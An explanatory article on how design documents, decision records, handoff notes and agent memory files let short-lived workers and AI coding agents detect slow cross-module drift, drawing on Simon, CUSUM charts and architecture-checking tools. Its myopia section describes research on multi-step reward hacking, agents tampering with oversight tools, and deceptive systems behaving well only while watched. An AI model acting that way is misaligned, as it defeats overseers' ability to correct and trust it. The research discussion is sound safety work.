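# Shared records as a substitute for a persistent agent in long projects

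## Slow drift, short-lived workers and the question of the record

Shared records are the design documents, decision logs, handoff notes and memory files that let one worker continue what another began. Large projects rely on them because few people stay from start to finish. They have become more important with AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks on their own, because these agents commonly work in short sessions and remember nothing from one session to the next unless someone wrote it down.

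It is unclear how much shared records can do, and slow change is the hard case for them. A persistent agent is one worker, human or AI, that stays on a project throughout and keeps its own memory and aims. Such an agent has at least a chance of noticing a problem that builds up over months. Short-lived workers see only slices of the project, each of which may look fine.

### A limit that no single change breaks

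A website might answer each request by running five separate programs, or services, one after another, with a limit of 1,000 milliseconds (ms) for the whole request. At first each service takes 160 ms, so a request takes 800 ms, which is 200 ms under the limit. Each service has its own test, which fails only if that service takes longer than 250 ms.

Each worker now makes one useful change to one service, which adds 2 ms. The worker runs the local test, sees it pass and leaves. If the changes fall evenly, then after 100 of them each service has had 20 and takes 160 + 20 × 2 = 200 ms. All five local tests pass with 50 ms to spare. But the total is now 5 × 200 = 1,000 ms, exactly at the limit, and the 101st change raises it to 1,002 ms.

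Worker 101 made the same kind of change as the other hundred. A step of 2 ms is 1.25 percent of one service's starting time, and a reviewer who looked at any one change would have had little reason to object. The local tests do not help much either. They keep passing until change 226, when one service first exceeds 250 ms and a request already takes 1,252 ms. A local test can also fail when the total is still well within the limit. If all the changes had fallen on a single service, its test would have failed at change 46, with the total at only 892 ms.

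Lowering each local limit to 200 ms works in this example, because five services at 200 ms cannot exceed 1,000 ms in total. But somebody had to divide the total by five and put the result into the tests, and the result holds only while there are five services. If a worker adds a sixth and copies the 200 ms limit from its neighbours, the tests will allow 1,200 ms, so the limits are themselves a record that somebody has to maintain.

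Each service is a module, a part of a system that a worker can change without opening up the others. Cross-module drift is a slow change in how modules fit together, made up of steps that are each too small to concern the worker who makes them. It can arise in any nearly decomposable system, one whose parts interact strongly inside modules and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon (1962) observed that inferring the properties of a complex system from those of its parts is not trivial. Here the inference only requires adding five numbers, but someone must have all five at once. Drift is harder to detect when two modules gradually come to use "customer" in different senses, because that difference, unlike milliseconds, cannot be added up.

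### Short view and short aim

The workers in the example are myopic, meaning that each handles one short task, sees only a small part of the project, and does not act for consequences beyond that task. This definition combines a limited view with limited aims, and a worker can have either one without the other.

A worker with a short view sees only an hour of work, the code of one module, or a limited amount of text, so it does not see the total time of a request. It might care a great deal about the 1,000 ms if it knew. A worker with a short aim may know that the total stands at 998 ms, but it gives no weight to what happens after its own task ends, because its training or contract rewards nothing else. A contractor paid per finished ticket can have a wide view and a short aim, while a devoted new employee on the first morning has a short view and a long aim. The difference matters for records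 because a document can show a worker more of the project but cannot by itself make the worker care about what happens after its task.

Engineers mostly treat a short view as a nuisance, but some AI safety researchers want a short aim on purpose. They worry about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A system that learns to collect reward over many steps may learn a plan whose early steps look harmless but whose outcome its overseers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They argue that longer tasks make oversight harder because the agent gets chances to tamper with the tools of oversight, has more courses of action, and reaches situations that humans know less well.

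Their remedy starts from the quantity that training maximises. At step *i* an ordinary system learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at zero only r(i) remains, and the system has nothing to gain from preparing the ground for a later step. To this Farquhar and colleagues add an approval term, a(i), which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The system then maximises r(i) + a(i). Foresight is still present, but it comes from the overseer, who must judge the action by how promising it seems and not by how it turned out.

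*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on this research programme, illustrates the attraction with a toy case. An agent can press a button that brings a reward of +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that declines gives up reward now for more reward later. A deceptive system makes the same trade when it behaves well while its trainers are watching, giving up some reward then to gain more afterwards. The essay's aim is therefore an agent that reliably presses the button.

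Pressing looks much worse as project work, though. The agent takes its +1 and leaves −10 to whoever comes next, much as each worker in the five-service example ships a feature and leaves the next a little less room. The disposition that should keep a system from scheming across time also leaves it without a motive to protect the 1,000 ms. If the myopia that makes workers safer also has a drawback, slow drift is a natural place to look for it.

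Farquhar and colleagues concede a different loss in performance. A system trained their way will miss excellent plans that its overseers cannot follow, such as the famous 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. They also think that current systems probably do not need the method. Drift is a more ordinary problem than missing a brilliant plan, since anyone can add five numbers, provided that someone is given the job.

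Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained under their objective has an incentive to influence the current state and rewards, but not later ones. A clear handoff note is an attempt to influence a later state, so the worker has no reason to write one unless the overseer's approval counts good notes as part of the present task. The approval term allows this. It could also penalise the 2 ms, but only if the overseer keeps track of the total. The overseer then has to take the long view in the worker's place, and needs a memory or a record of their own to do so.

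*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and warns that training an agent for a short-term aim may not be enough to make it reason that way. Agents that expect their predecessors and successors to reason as they do might all decline to press the button. If every agent presses, each gains 1 and loses 10, ending at −9. If none does, each ends at 0, so they are all 9 better off without having to negotiate. This cooperation is a defect for safety, and while a project manager might welcome it, they could hardly plan on it.

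### Sessions that start without memory

AI coding agents have a short view because a language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the output of the commands it has run, and the conversation so far. Anthropic mentions windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A large project and its history can be many times larger than that.

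A session is one continuous run of work, and each new one starts with a fresh context window. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, say the core challenge for long-running agents is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner cited in InfoQ (2026), likens each new window to amnesia. He credits records and checks with solving the problem: a structured list of features to build, tests the agent must run, progress saved in small steps, and a start-up script that gives every session a working program to begin from.

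When a long session fills the context window, the software replaces the agent's working history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) warns that the summary can omit details the agent still needs. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, so the file's contents survive, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

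Technology companies have begun to offer agents they call "persistent". *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam) describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, all of which can keep working after the user closes the application or locks the device. OpenAI also advertises that a Dot retains context across ongoing projects. This commercial sense is looser than the one defined above. An agent can run day and night and still be a model that rereads its stored notes at every restart, in which case the record is what persists. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines agent memory in these terms, as storage that lets an agent keep facts, preferences and past actions across separate sessions.

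### The kinds of record

A record, in the broad sense, is any lasting text or data that later workers read instead of relying on memory. The main kinds serve different purposes, and the five-service project could use all of them.

| Kind of record | What it is for | A possible entry in the five-service project |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | Setting out how the parts should fit together | Five services run in turn; the whole finishes within 1,000 ms |
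| Decision record | Stating one design decision, with its date, reasons and expected consequences | Why the local limit is 250 ms and not 200 |
| Handoff note | Giving the next worker the state of unfinished work | The new cache in service three is half built |
| Context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Giving a coding agent standing instructions at the start of each session | Time a complete request before saving a change |
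| Memory file | Keeping what agents have noted for later sessions | Timings of service four vary from run to run |
| Change history | Showing who changed what, and when | One hundred entries, none of them alarming |
| Baseline | Fixing the starting value or rule against which to compare later states | 160 ms per service, 800 ms in all |

A decision record differs from a bare rule because it gives reasons. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* gives the example of a format for error messages. An instruction to use the format is enough for a later contributor to comply, but an explanation of which field client programs read, and which is only for display, helps the contributor decide what to do when requirements change. The 250 ms limit is similar. Workers who don't know that it allows for occasional slow runs can obey it or ignore it, but they can't judge whether it still makes sense.

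Context files and memory files differ mainly in who writes them. People usually write the context file, though Claude Code can draft one. The agent writes the memory files itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves what it learns about the user, the corrections it receives, project decisions it could not derive from the code, and pointers to information held elsewhere. It skips what it can work out from the code. This is sensible, but a worker might also not save a current timing because it can always measure it again, and later workers need the old timings to detect drift.

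These files also differ in how widely they are shared. Claude Code's own notes stay on one machine, so two workers on different machines can accumulate different notes about the same project. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers who build their own agents, lets an agent create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which several agents can use one store. The service logs every write, and developers can trace where a piece of information came from or restore an earlier version.

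### Preserving, noticing and acting

An engineer who had stayed with the five services from beginning to end would probably remember that a request once took 800 ms. She might notice that it was getting close to a second, and she would have the standing and the motive to hold back the next feature until someone had made requests faster. She could also fail at any of this. A substitute for her has to do each part separately: preserve the information, get someone to notice what it means, and get someone to act.

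Storage is cheap, so the hard part of preserving a record is choosing what to keep. In introducing its work on agent memory, Anthropic writes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Worker 12 cannot know that 2 ms will matter at change 101. Notes also pile up, and a person or a process has to prune them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions and curates the stored memories. Such curation determines whether the original 160 ms is still on file a year later.

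All the figures can be on file without anyone adding them up. When a session starts, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its memory files, whichever comes first. The agent opens the detailed notes when it judges that it needs them, and a worker with a task in service three has no evident reason to open a note about service five. Even a worker that sees all five timings must think to add them up and compare the sum with the limit and the starting total. Builders of agent memory seem to have put more effort into storage than into this step. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, quotes a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents that found the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it. Governing stored state is not quite the same as noticing what it shows, but the imbalance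 is relevant to both.

Someone then has to act on the problem. After 95 changes the total is 990 ms, but a worker who has read and understood every note still has a ticket to finish, and an instruction in the context file may not be enough to stop that worker. Anthropic states that Claude treats these files as context, not enforced configuration, and that strict compliance is not guaranteed. For a rule that must hold whatever the model decides, the company recommends a hook, a command that the software runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every commit (the step that saves a change to the project's history).

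A hook that timed the complete request could block change 101, but worker 101 can then cut 2 ms from its own change and leave the project at exactly 1,000 ms, where worker 102 runs into the same limit. Making room for later changes may require undoing something in another service, which worker 101 can't see, and helping later workers isn't part of its goal.

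## What a record must carry for slow drift to show

Simon's theory of nearly decomposable systems suggests that a record needs to carry only a few quantities. Statistical work on detecting change shows how short-lived workers can use those quantities to detect drift, even when each worker sees only one small step.

### One thermometer per room

According to Simon, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them, but only in an aggregate way.

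Herbert Simon's "The Architecture of Complexity" describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, with a thermometer in every cubicle. At first, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the paper's numerical table, the rate of heat flow is 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 between cubicles in different rooms.

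Simon says that once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how temperatures across the building continue to change. A useful record of the building could therefore list one dated temperature per room and leave out the cubicles.

In the five-service project, the functions inside one service may gain or lose time at each other's expense, but a worker elsewhere needs only the service's overall time. The services hardly disturb each other in the short run, which is also why each local test could keep passing. The analogy is limited because heat evens out by itself, while nothing pulls the running times of five services towards an equilibrium. The project can use Simon's way of describing a system in a few numbers, but not his prediction of where the system will end up.

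### Two modules, two speeds

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, gave the idea its mathematical form. They treated a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems with an aggregate system laid over them, which has one variable for each subsystem. The computer scientist Pierre-Jacques Courtois later restated their theorems for systems that change in steps. In such a system a matrix P states how much each variable takes from every other variable in one step, and it has the form

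P = P* + εC

P* is block-diagonal, with one square block for each module and zeros everywhere else, so it contains no links between modules. C holds the pattern of links between modules, and the small number ε sets their strength. The entries of C are at most 1 in absolute value, and each row sums to zero.

The smallest interesting case has two modules, A and B, with two variables each. At every step, each variable exchanges 0.4 with its neighbour in its own module and 0.01 with its counterpart in the other module.

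| New value of | from A1 | from A2 | from B1 | from B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

With ε = 0.01, each block of P* has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, while C has −1 on the diagonal and 1 in each entry that links two counterparts. The characteristic roots of P, the factors by which its basic patterns are multiplied at each step, are 1, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.18. The root of 1 belongs to the overall average, which never changes. Differences inside a module shrink to about 0.2 of their size at each step and soon become negligible. The difference between the modules shrinks only to 0.98 of its size at each step, so it takes about 34 steps to halve (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98).

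Starting from 100, 60, 30 and 10, the values develop as follows.

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap between module averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 75.5 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| 34 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 8.0 |

A1 falls by nearly 17 during the first step, mostly because of its neighbour, and by 0.3 at step 34. A worker who watches only one of these steps learns little about the slow movement of the two modules towards each other, which accounts for nearly everything that happens after step 3.

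Two numbers are enough to follow the drift. The average of module A at the next step is 0.99 times its present average plus 0.01 times the average of module B, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Anyone who has the two averages can reproduce the last column of the table without seeing the four variables. The calculation is exact here because the links between the modules are symmetrical, but in general it is an approximation. *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* (Courtois, 1971) explains why it works. If the links are weak enough, the variables inside a module stay in nearly the same ratio to each other as they would without those links, so a single figure for the module determines all of them.

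The record must use the right aggregates. If a worker had grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, the two group averages after three steps would be 50.1 and 49.9, and the system would appear to have settled even though the actual modules were still 56.5 apart. A subsystem may also need more than one aggregate. According to *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, a paper on simplifying models of this kind, Ando and Simon's result holds when each subsystem has one significant characteristic root, which roughly means one slow movement of its own. A room whose thick stone floor warms and cools more slowly than the air above it would need two thermometers.

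Courtois extends the scheme to several levels, where each variable aggregates variables from the level below. A large project could keep one figure for each service, one for each group of services and one for the whole project. The higher figures change more slowly, so workers could update them less often.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A reading for each module describes the present state, but drift only shows when somebody compares readings from two dates. The comparison is simple if workers can measure the total again at any time. Suppose the record of the five-service project holds the starting total of 800 ms and a rule that a worker must object when the total has grown by more than 5 percent, or 40 ms. Change 20 brings the total to 840 ms, which the rule allows. Change 21 brings it to 842 ms, and the worker making that change objects while the total is still 158 ms below the limit.

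Now suppose that each worker, on finishing, replaces the stored total with the new one. Worker 1 compares 802 ms with 800 ms, a growth of 0.25 percent. Worker 101 compares 1,002 ms with 1,000 ms, a growth of 0.2 percent. The 5 percent rule never triggers an objection, and the percentage growth even shrinks slightly as the project gets slower. Every worker measures correctly and keeps the file up to date, but replacing the old total hides the drift.

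Many projects would do something in between and renew the baseline at each release. If a project renews it every *m* changes and tolerates growth of *T*, a steady drift of up to *T/m* per change can continue indefinitely. With *T* at 40 ms and a release every 20 changes, that limit is 2 ms per change. If releases came every 25 changes instead, the same 2 ms drift would exceed the tolerance at the 21st change after a release, and the worker making that change would object.

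A baseline sometimes has to change. If the project adds a sixth service that takes 160 ms, comparing the new total with 800 ms makes little sense. The worker can add an entry of 960 ms for six services, with the date and the reason, and leave the old entry in place so that later readers can still see that the first five started at 800 ms.

Noise has little effect on this method. If timings of the complete request have a standard deviation of 4 ms, the difference between two timings has a standard deviation of about 5.7 ms, however many changes separate them. A drift of 40 ms after 20 changes is therefore easy to detect.

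### Passing on a running sum

Sometimes nobody can measure the total. The complete system may run only on a customer's machines, so each worker can only time one service before and after a change. Suppose the measured differences average 2 ms when there is drift and zero when there is none, with noise of standard deviation 4 ms. A single difference is then very weak evidence, because about 31 percent of the changes in a drifting project will appear to have made their service faster.

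Adding up all the differences is better, but the noise accumulates too. After 64 changes without any drift, the sum has a standard deviation of 32 ms. A long run of measurements that are low by chance can also leave the sum far below zero, and a drift that starts later must make up that shortfall before anyone notices it.

The statistician Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which factories have used ever since to monitor production. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give its standard form. For upward drift it is

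S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + d(n) − k)

where d(n) is the difference that worker *n* measures and *k* is a small allowance that the worker subtracts each time. If S(n) exceeds a limit *h*, the worker raises an alarm. With *k* at 1 ms and measured differences of 5, −5, 6, 1 and 4 ms, the sum goes from 0 to 4, 0, 5, 5 and 8. The second worker's result would have been −2, so it became zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the reset: a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, and discarding it lets the chart start afresh when evidence of a shift begins to appear.

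To detect slow drift, each worker needs only the previous sum, the allowance and the limit. A handoff note with these three numbers replaces a complete log or someone who has been there since the beginning.

How well it works depends on the limit. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay quote an approximation by the statistician Siegmund for the average number of observations before an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

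Here Δ is the true drift minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166, with the drift, *k* and *h* measured in standard deviations of the noise. For an alarm at 32 ms, *h* is 32/4 = 8 and *b* is 9.166. With a drift of 2 ms, Δ is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, and the formula gives an average wait of 28.7 changes before the alarm. Without drift, Δ is −0.25, and the average wait for a false alarm is 738 changes. The table also includes two other limits.

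| Alarm limit | Average changes until an alarm, drift of 2 ms | Average changes until a false alarm, no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 17 | 142 |
| 32 ms | 29 | 738 |
| 48 ms | 45 | about 5,700 |

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives general bounds that agree with the middle row but are much looser. Under these bounds, false alarms are more than 54 changes apart on average, and the delay is at most about 35 changes.

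A worker without the sum could still apply a rule to each measurement separately. To keep false alarms about as rare, at one in 741 changes, the rule would have to ignore every measured difference below 12 ms, or three standard deviations. If the project drifted by 2 ms per change, the alarm would then come after 161 changes on average, long after the project had broken the 1,000 ms limit. Adding only the sum to the note brings the average down to 29 changes, when the project has used about 57 of its 200 ms.

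*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) counts a detection as a success only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change. If it must come on the very first observation, the best rule uses only the current observation. With a longer window, the best rule combines the evidence from that window and can drop anything older. Slow drift needs a long window, but this result suggests that older entries in a record may still be safe to prune.

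The delay is counted in observations, not time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that a delay of 60 samples means two months with daily samples and one second with 60 samples a second. A busy team of coding agents might make 29 changes in an afternoon.

*FAST* (2026) notes that the standard theory also assumes every observation reaches the detector. In a project, every worker must therefore update the sum. If half of them forget, at random, the delay roughly doubles to 57 changes and the project uses about 115 ms before the alarm. It is worse if workers leave out changes that seem too small to mention, because those changes make up the drift.

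### How little memory a test needs

The cumulative sum shows that a record carrying a single number can help reveal slow drift. In the late 1960s, Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman began studying how little memory statistical inference needs, and the theory suits short-lived workers well. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) describes the setting as equivalent to a chain of agents, each of whom sees only the current observation and the previous agent's message. The paper contrasts this with the easier blackboard model, in which every agent can read all earlier messages. A handoff note that each worker overwrites fits the chain model, while a log that workers only add to fits the blackboard model.

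Suppose the message can take one of S values and the workers must decide between two hypotheses, p and q, about where their observations come from. Hellman and Cover found the lowest long-run probability of error that any fixed rule can approach, if the rule may also use chance. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, state it as

1 / (1 + √(γ^(S−1)))

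where γ measures how strong the best single pieces of evidence are. It is the largest value of q(x)/p(x) that any observation x can give, multiplied by the largest value of p(x)/q(x).

Suppose each worker in the five-service project reports only whether the service seems to have become slower or faster. Without drift, half the reports are "slower". With a drift of 2 ms and the noise assumed above, 69 percent are. Then γ is (0.69/0.50) × (0.50/0.31), or about 2.24. A one-bit message gives an error of 40 percent, barely better than guessing. The error falls to 23 percent with two bits, 5.6 percent with three and about 0.2 percent with four.

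Hellman and Cover's rule is a counter with a floor and a ceiling. Each report of "slower" moves it up by one and each report of "faster" moves it down by one, but once it reaches either end, it leaves only with a small probability. The top means drift and the bottom means none. Berg and colleagues point out that the more obvious method of counting all the "slower" reports uses memory less well, because the workers must also keep track of the total number of reports. The error from counting falls much more slowly as memory grows than the error from Hellman and Cover's rule.

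These results assume that the project either has been drifting from the start or never will, and that the workers have unlimited time to find out which. A counter that hardly ever leaves its end positions is accurate in the long run but slow to react to a drift that begins at change 500. The cumulative sum reacts faster but occasionally raises a false alarm. The four-bit result is better read as a sign that memory size is rarely the obstacle than as a design to follow.

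If the rule for updating the record may vary with time, the record needs even fewer possible values. Cover showed that three are then enough to make the error as small as one likes. Berg and colleagues leave such rules out of their survey because they need a clock, and storing the clock for *n* observations takes a number of bits proportional to log *n*. This matters less in a software project, where the change history already numbers the changes.

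Real changes are also less regular than the theory's observations, which all come from the same distribution. Managoli and Prabhakaran give each of the two hypotheses a set of possible distributions. At each step, an adversary who knows all the memory's past states chooses a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The lowest achievable error then depends on the pair of distributions, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. For the slower-or-faster reports, the earlier figures still hold as long as the chance of "slower" never rises above 50 percent in a healthy project and never falls below 69 percent in a drifting one.

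### Where a few numbers are not enough

All these methods track a quantity that someone chose in advance. A running sum of milliseconds shows nothing about memory use or about a growing difference in how "customer" is defined in two services. Even for milliseconds, the user must decide beforehand how large a drift to look for. Bourazas notes that *k* is usually set to half the shift that the chart should detect. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the earliest theory assumed that the distributions before and after the change were both known.

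The sum is still useful if the guess is wrong. If the drift is 1 ms per change instead of 2, the chart with a limit of 32 ms takes 84 changes on average to raise an alarm, and the project has lost 84 ms by then. At 0.5 ms per change, it takes 211 changes, and the project has lost about 105 ms. Slower drift therefore uses up more of the margin before the alarm. The alarm is also weaker evidence of drift, because a healthy project produces one every 738 changes.

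Simon's argument for small records depends on the modules being weakly linked. He says that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are common in nature. He also gives an exception from economics, where most goods depend on a few others but consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. A database that every service uses is a similar case in software, and workers who depend on it may need more than one figure about it.

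The links can also grow stronger over time. A worker who lets service three read directly from service five's storage, to save a few milliseconds, raises ε a little. If others do the same, the modules gradually stop being separate enough to justify one number each, which is itself a form of cross-module drift. Courtois gives a condition that workers could monitor. In a system that moves at random between states, it is enough that, from every state, the chance of staying in the current module at the next step is much larger than the chance of leaving it. In the four-variable case, these chances are 0.99 and 0.01. A rough equivalent for a software project might be the share of calls that cross from one service to another, recorded with its own baseline.

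The approximation gets worse as ε grows. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates its accuracy to the strongest link between modules and to the modules' internal structure. According to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), the error is of the order of ε, so doubling a weak link roughly doubles the error.

In a lopsided version of the four-variable case, for example, only A1 and B1 exchange anything between the modules, at 0.02 per step. Once the modules have settled, A2 is about 5 percent further from the overall average than A1, and one number still describes both fairly well. If the exchange is 0.2 instead, A2 is 62 percent further away. A forecast from the module averages alone would then put the halving time of the gap between the modules at 3.1 steps, when it is actually 4.2.

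Somebody also has to know which variables belong together. Kreinovich and Shpak (2006), in *Aggregability is NP-Hard*, prove that finding these groups from a system's equations is NP-hard, even when the system is linear and there are only two groups. This means that no efficient method can work in all cases unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The proof takes a known hard problem, whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given target, and constructs a linear system that splits into two valid groups exactly when the answer is yes. Checking every division is impractical for large systems, since even 30 variables can be split into two groups in more than 500 million ways.

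This result concerns the worst case and exact grouping, so it does not rule out finding modules in practice. Kreinovich and Shpak say that in many actual problems people know how to divide the variables. They also show that finding the right combination of variables for each group is easy once the groups are known, and that the difficulty disappears if groups may overlap. The people who design a software system usually draw its modules before they write any code. A design document that records where the module boundaries lie, and which one quantity matters across each of them, can therefore spare later workers a search they might not be able to carry out.

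## Checking the work against design documents and decision records

Later workers can also compare the code with a design document. Someone states a decision and derives a rule from it, and a person or a program checks the code against the rule. If they differ, someone repairs the code or corrects the document. None of this requires anyone to remember the project, so in principle a chain of myopic workers could do all of it.

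### Violation and neglect

A software system's architecture is its division into parts and the constraints on how those parts fit together. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) described two ways a system departs from its architecture. Architectural erosion comes from violations, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. It causes fewer disasters, but the system loses clarity of form and becomes harder to adapt. Drift also leads to erosion, because an obscure architecture is easier to violate.

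Cross-module drift can occur with or without breaking a written rule. If the design forbids other services from opening service five's storage, a worker who lets service three read from it breaks that rule and erodes the architecture. However, the first hundred workers who each added 2 ms broke no written rule.

Perry and Wolf wanted architects to state only the necessary constraints and to mark which ones are load-bearing. This keeps the rules few and clear, but it leaves everything else to the workers' discretion, which is where drift in Perry and Wolf's sense occurs.

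### Comparing a drawing with the code

Engineers often think of a system as a drawing of boxes and arrows. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, observed that such drawings are almost always inaccurate and developed a method for locating the inaccuracies. The engineer draws a high-level model, with a box for each module and an arrow for each expected interaction. A tool extracts a source model from the code, such as a list of which functions call which. The engineer also writes a mapping that assigns files or functions to boxes.

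Let H be the set of arrows that the engineer drew, and M the set of arrows that the tool finds once it has translated functions into boxes. The reflexion model sorts them as follows:

- Convergences, H ∩ M, are arrows in both the drawing and the code.
- Divergences, M \ H, are arrows in the code that the engineer did not expect.
- Absences, H \ M, are arrows in the drawing with nothing in the code behind them.

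Suppose the design has each of the five services pass the request to the next, so that H contains 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. The tool finds 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 3→5. The first three are convergences, 3→5 is a divergence and 4→5 is an absence. A worker on their first day could tell from this that service three has begun to bypass service four.

Murphy and colleagues' main example involved such a newcomer. A developer who knew other Unix systems wanted to understand how NetBSD, an operating system of about 250,000 lines of code, managed its virtual memory. He drew the modules and calls he would expect in any Unix system. He needed only seven lines to map the source code to his drawing, because a single line could assign every file with "pager" in its name to a box called Pager. The tool compared his drawing with more than 15,000 calls and displayed the result in twenty seconds. One divergence ran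 from the file system to the pager. He investigated and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. Anyone planning to change either module would need to know about this dependency.

He computed and interpreted several of these models in an hour, so a short-lived worker could do the same. But he based his drawing on general knowledge of Unix, so a divergence might only mean that NetBSD's designers had chosen differently. To detect erosion, he would have needed a drawing of what they intended. The mapping can also become a large record. A Microsoft engineer who applied the method to Excel, which had more than a million lines of code, wrote almost 1,000 mapping entries.

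The tool labels each arrow with the number of calls it represents. These counts help people notice gradual change, because the sorting depends only on whether an arrow exists. If calls from service two to service three grow from 6 to 60, the arrow is still a convergence, although the services have become much harder to separate.

### Decisions with their reasons

A decision record gives a later worker the reason for a design, which an arrow in a diagram does not. The software developer Michael Nygard proposed the usual format in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, while small ones at least have a chance. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends keeping each record to a single page, and notes that Nygard coined the name but did not invent the decision log.

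arc42, a project that publishes templates for architecture documents, lists the five parts of Nygard's format. A record for the five-service project might look like this.

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | ADR 12: Only service five opens its own storage |
| Context | Other services need customer data, and the storage format will probably change next year |
| Decision | Other services ask service five for the data |
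| Status | Accepted |
| Consequences | Service five can change its format alone; each lookup costs the other services about 3 ms |

According to arc42, the consequences listed in a decision record should include the bad ones. A worker who wants to save 3 ms by reading the storage directly can then see that the team knew about the delay and accepted it. When a team changes its mind, it can change the old record's status to "superseded" and refer to the new record, so later workers can still see what the earlier decision was.

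### One rule as an automatic check

ADR 12 is still only text, and a worker in a hurry may not read it. To turn it into a check, someone has to name the folders it concerns. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, used a structure of this kind for the rules they tested:

```
covered:    services/
exempt:     services/five/
forbidden:  services/five/storage/
```

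Suppose a worker adds this line to the file `services/three/orders.py`:

```
from services.five.storage import customers
```

This is an import statement, a line that lets one file use code from another. The checker confirms that the file is in a covered folder and not in an exempt one. It then works out which folder each import statement points to and finds that this one points to a forbidden folder. It can report the file, the line and the number of the decision record, so the worker can look up the reason for the rule when it matters.

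Many teams run such checks through continuous integration, a system that builds and tests each change before it is merged into the shared code. Some of the projects in Ghimire and Damian's study used ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code, to enforce their import rules. A single forbidden import breaks ADR 12, so checking it requires no running total, unlike checking a limit on response time.

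The check detects only dependencies that appear as imports. If a worker in service three connects to service five's database by its network address, the file may import only an ordinary database library, and the checker will pass it. Ghimire and Damian counted only static imports, so they missed dependencies that appear only in build files or that a program loads while running. They also cite a benchmark in which ten checking tools found, on average, 77 percent of the dependencies in the test code.

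### Language models as judges

Many decisions, such as how a service should handle a failed request, can't be checked by looking at imports. Checking them means reading the decision and the code together, and a language model can do this for far more records than a person would have time for.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect such violations, using 980 decision records from 109 GitHub repositories. Some records contained several decisions, so the study covered 1,317 decisions in all. The projects were large and active, each with more than 28,696 lines of code and more than 1,184 commits. The researchers included decisions marked "proposed" or "WIP" (work in progress), so some of the violations may be plans that nobody had carried out yet.

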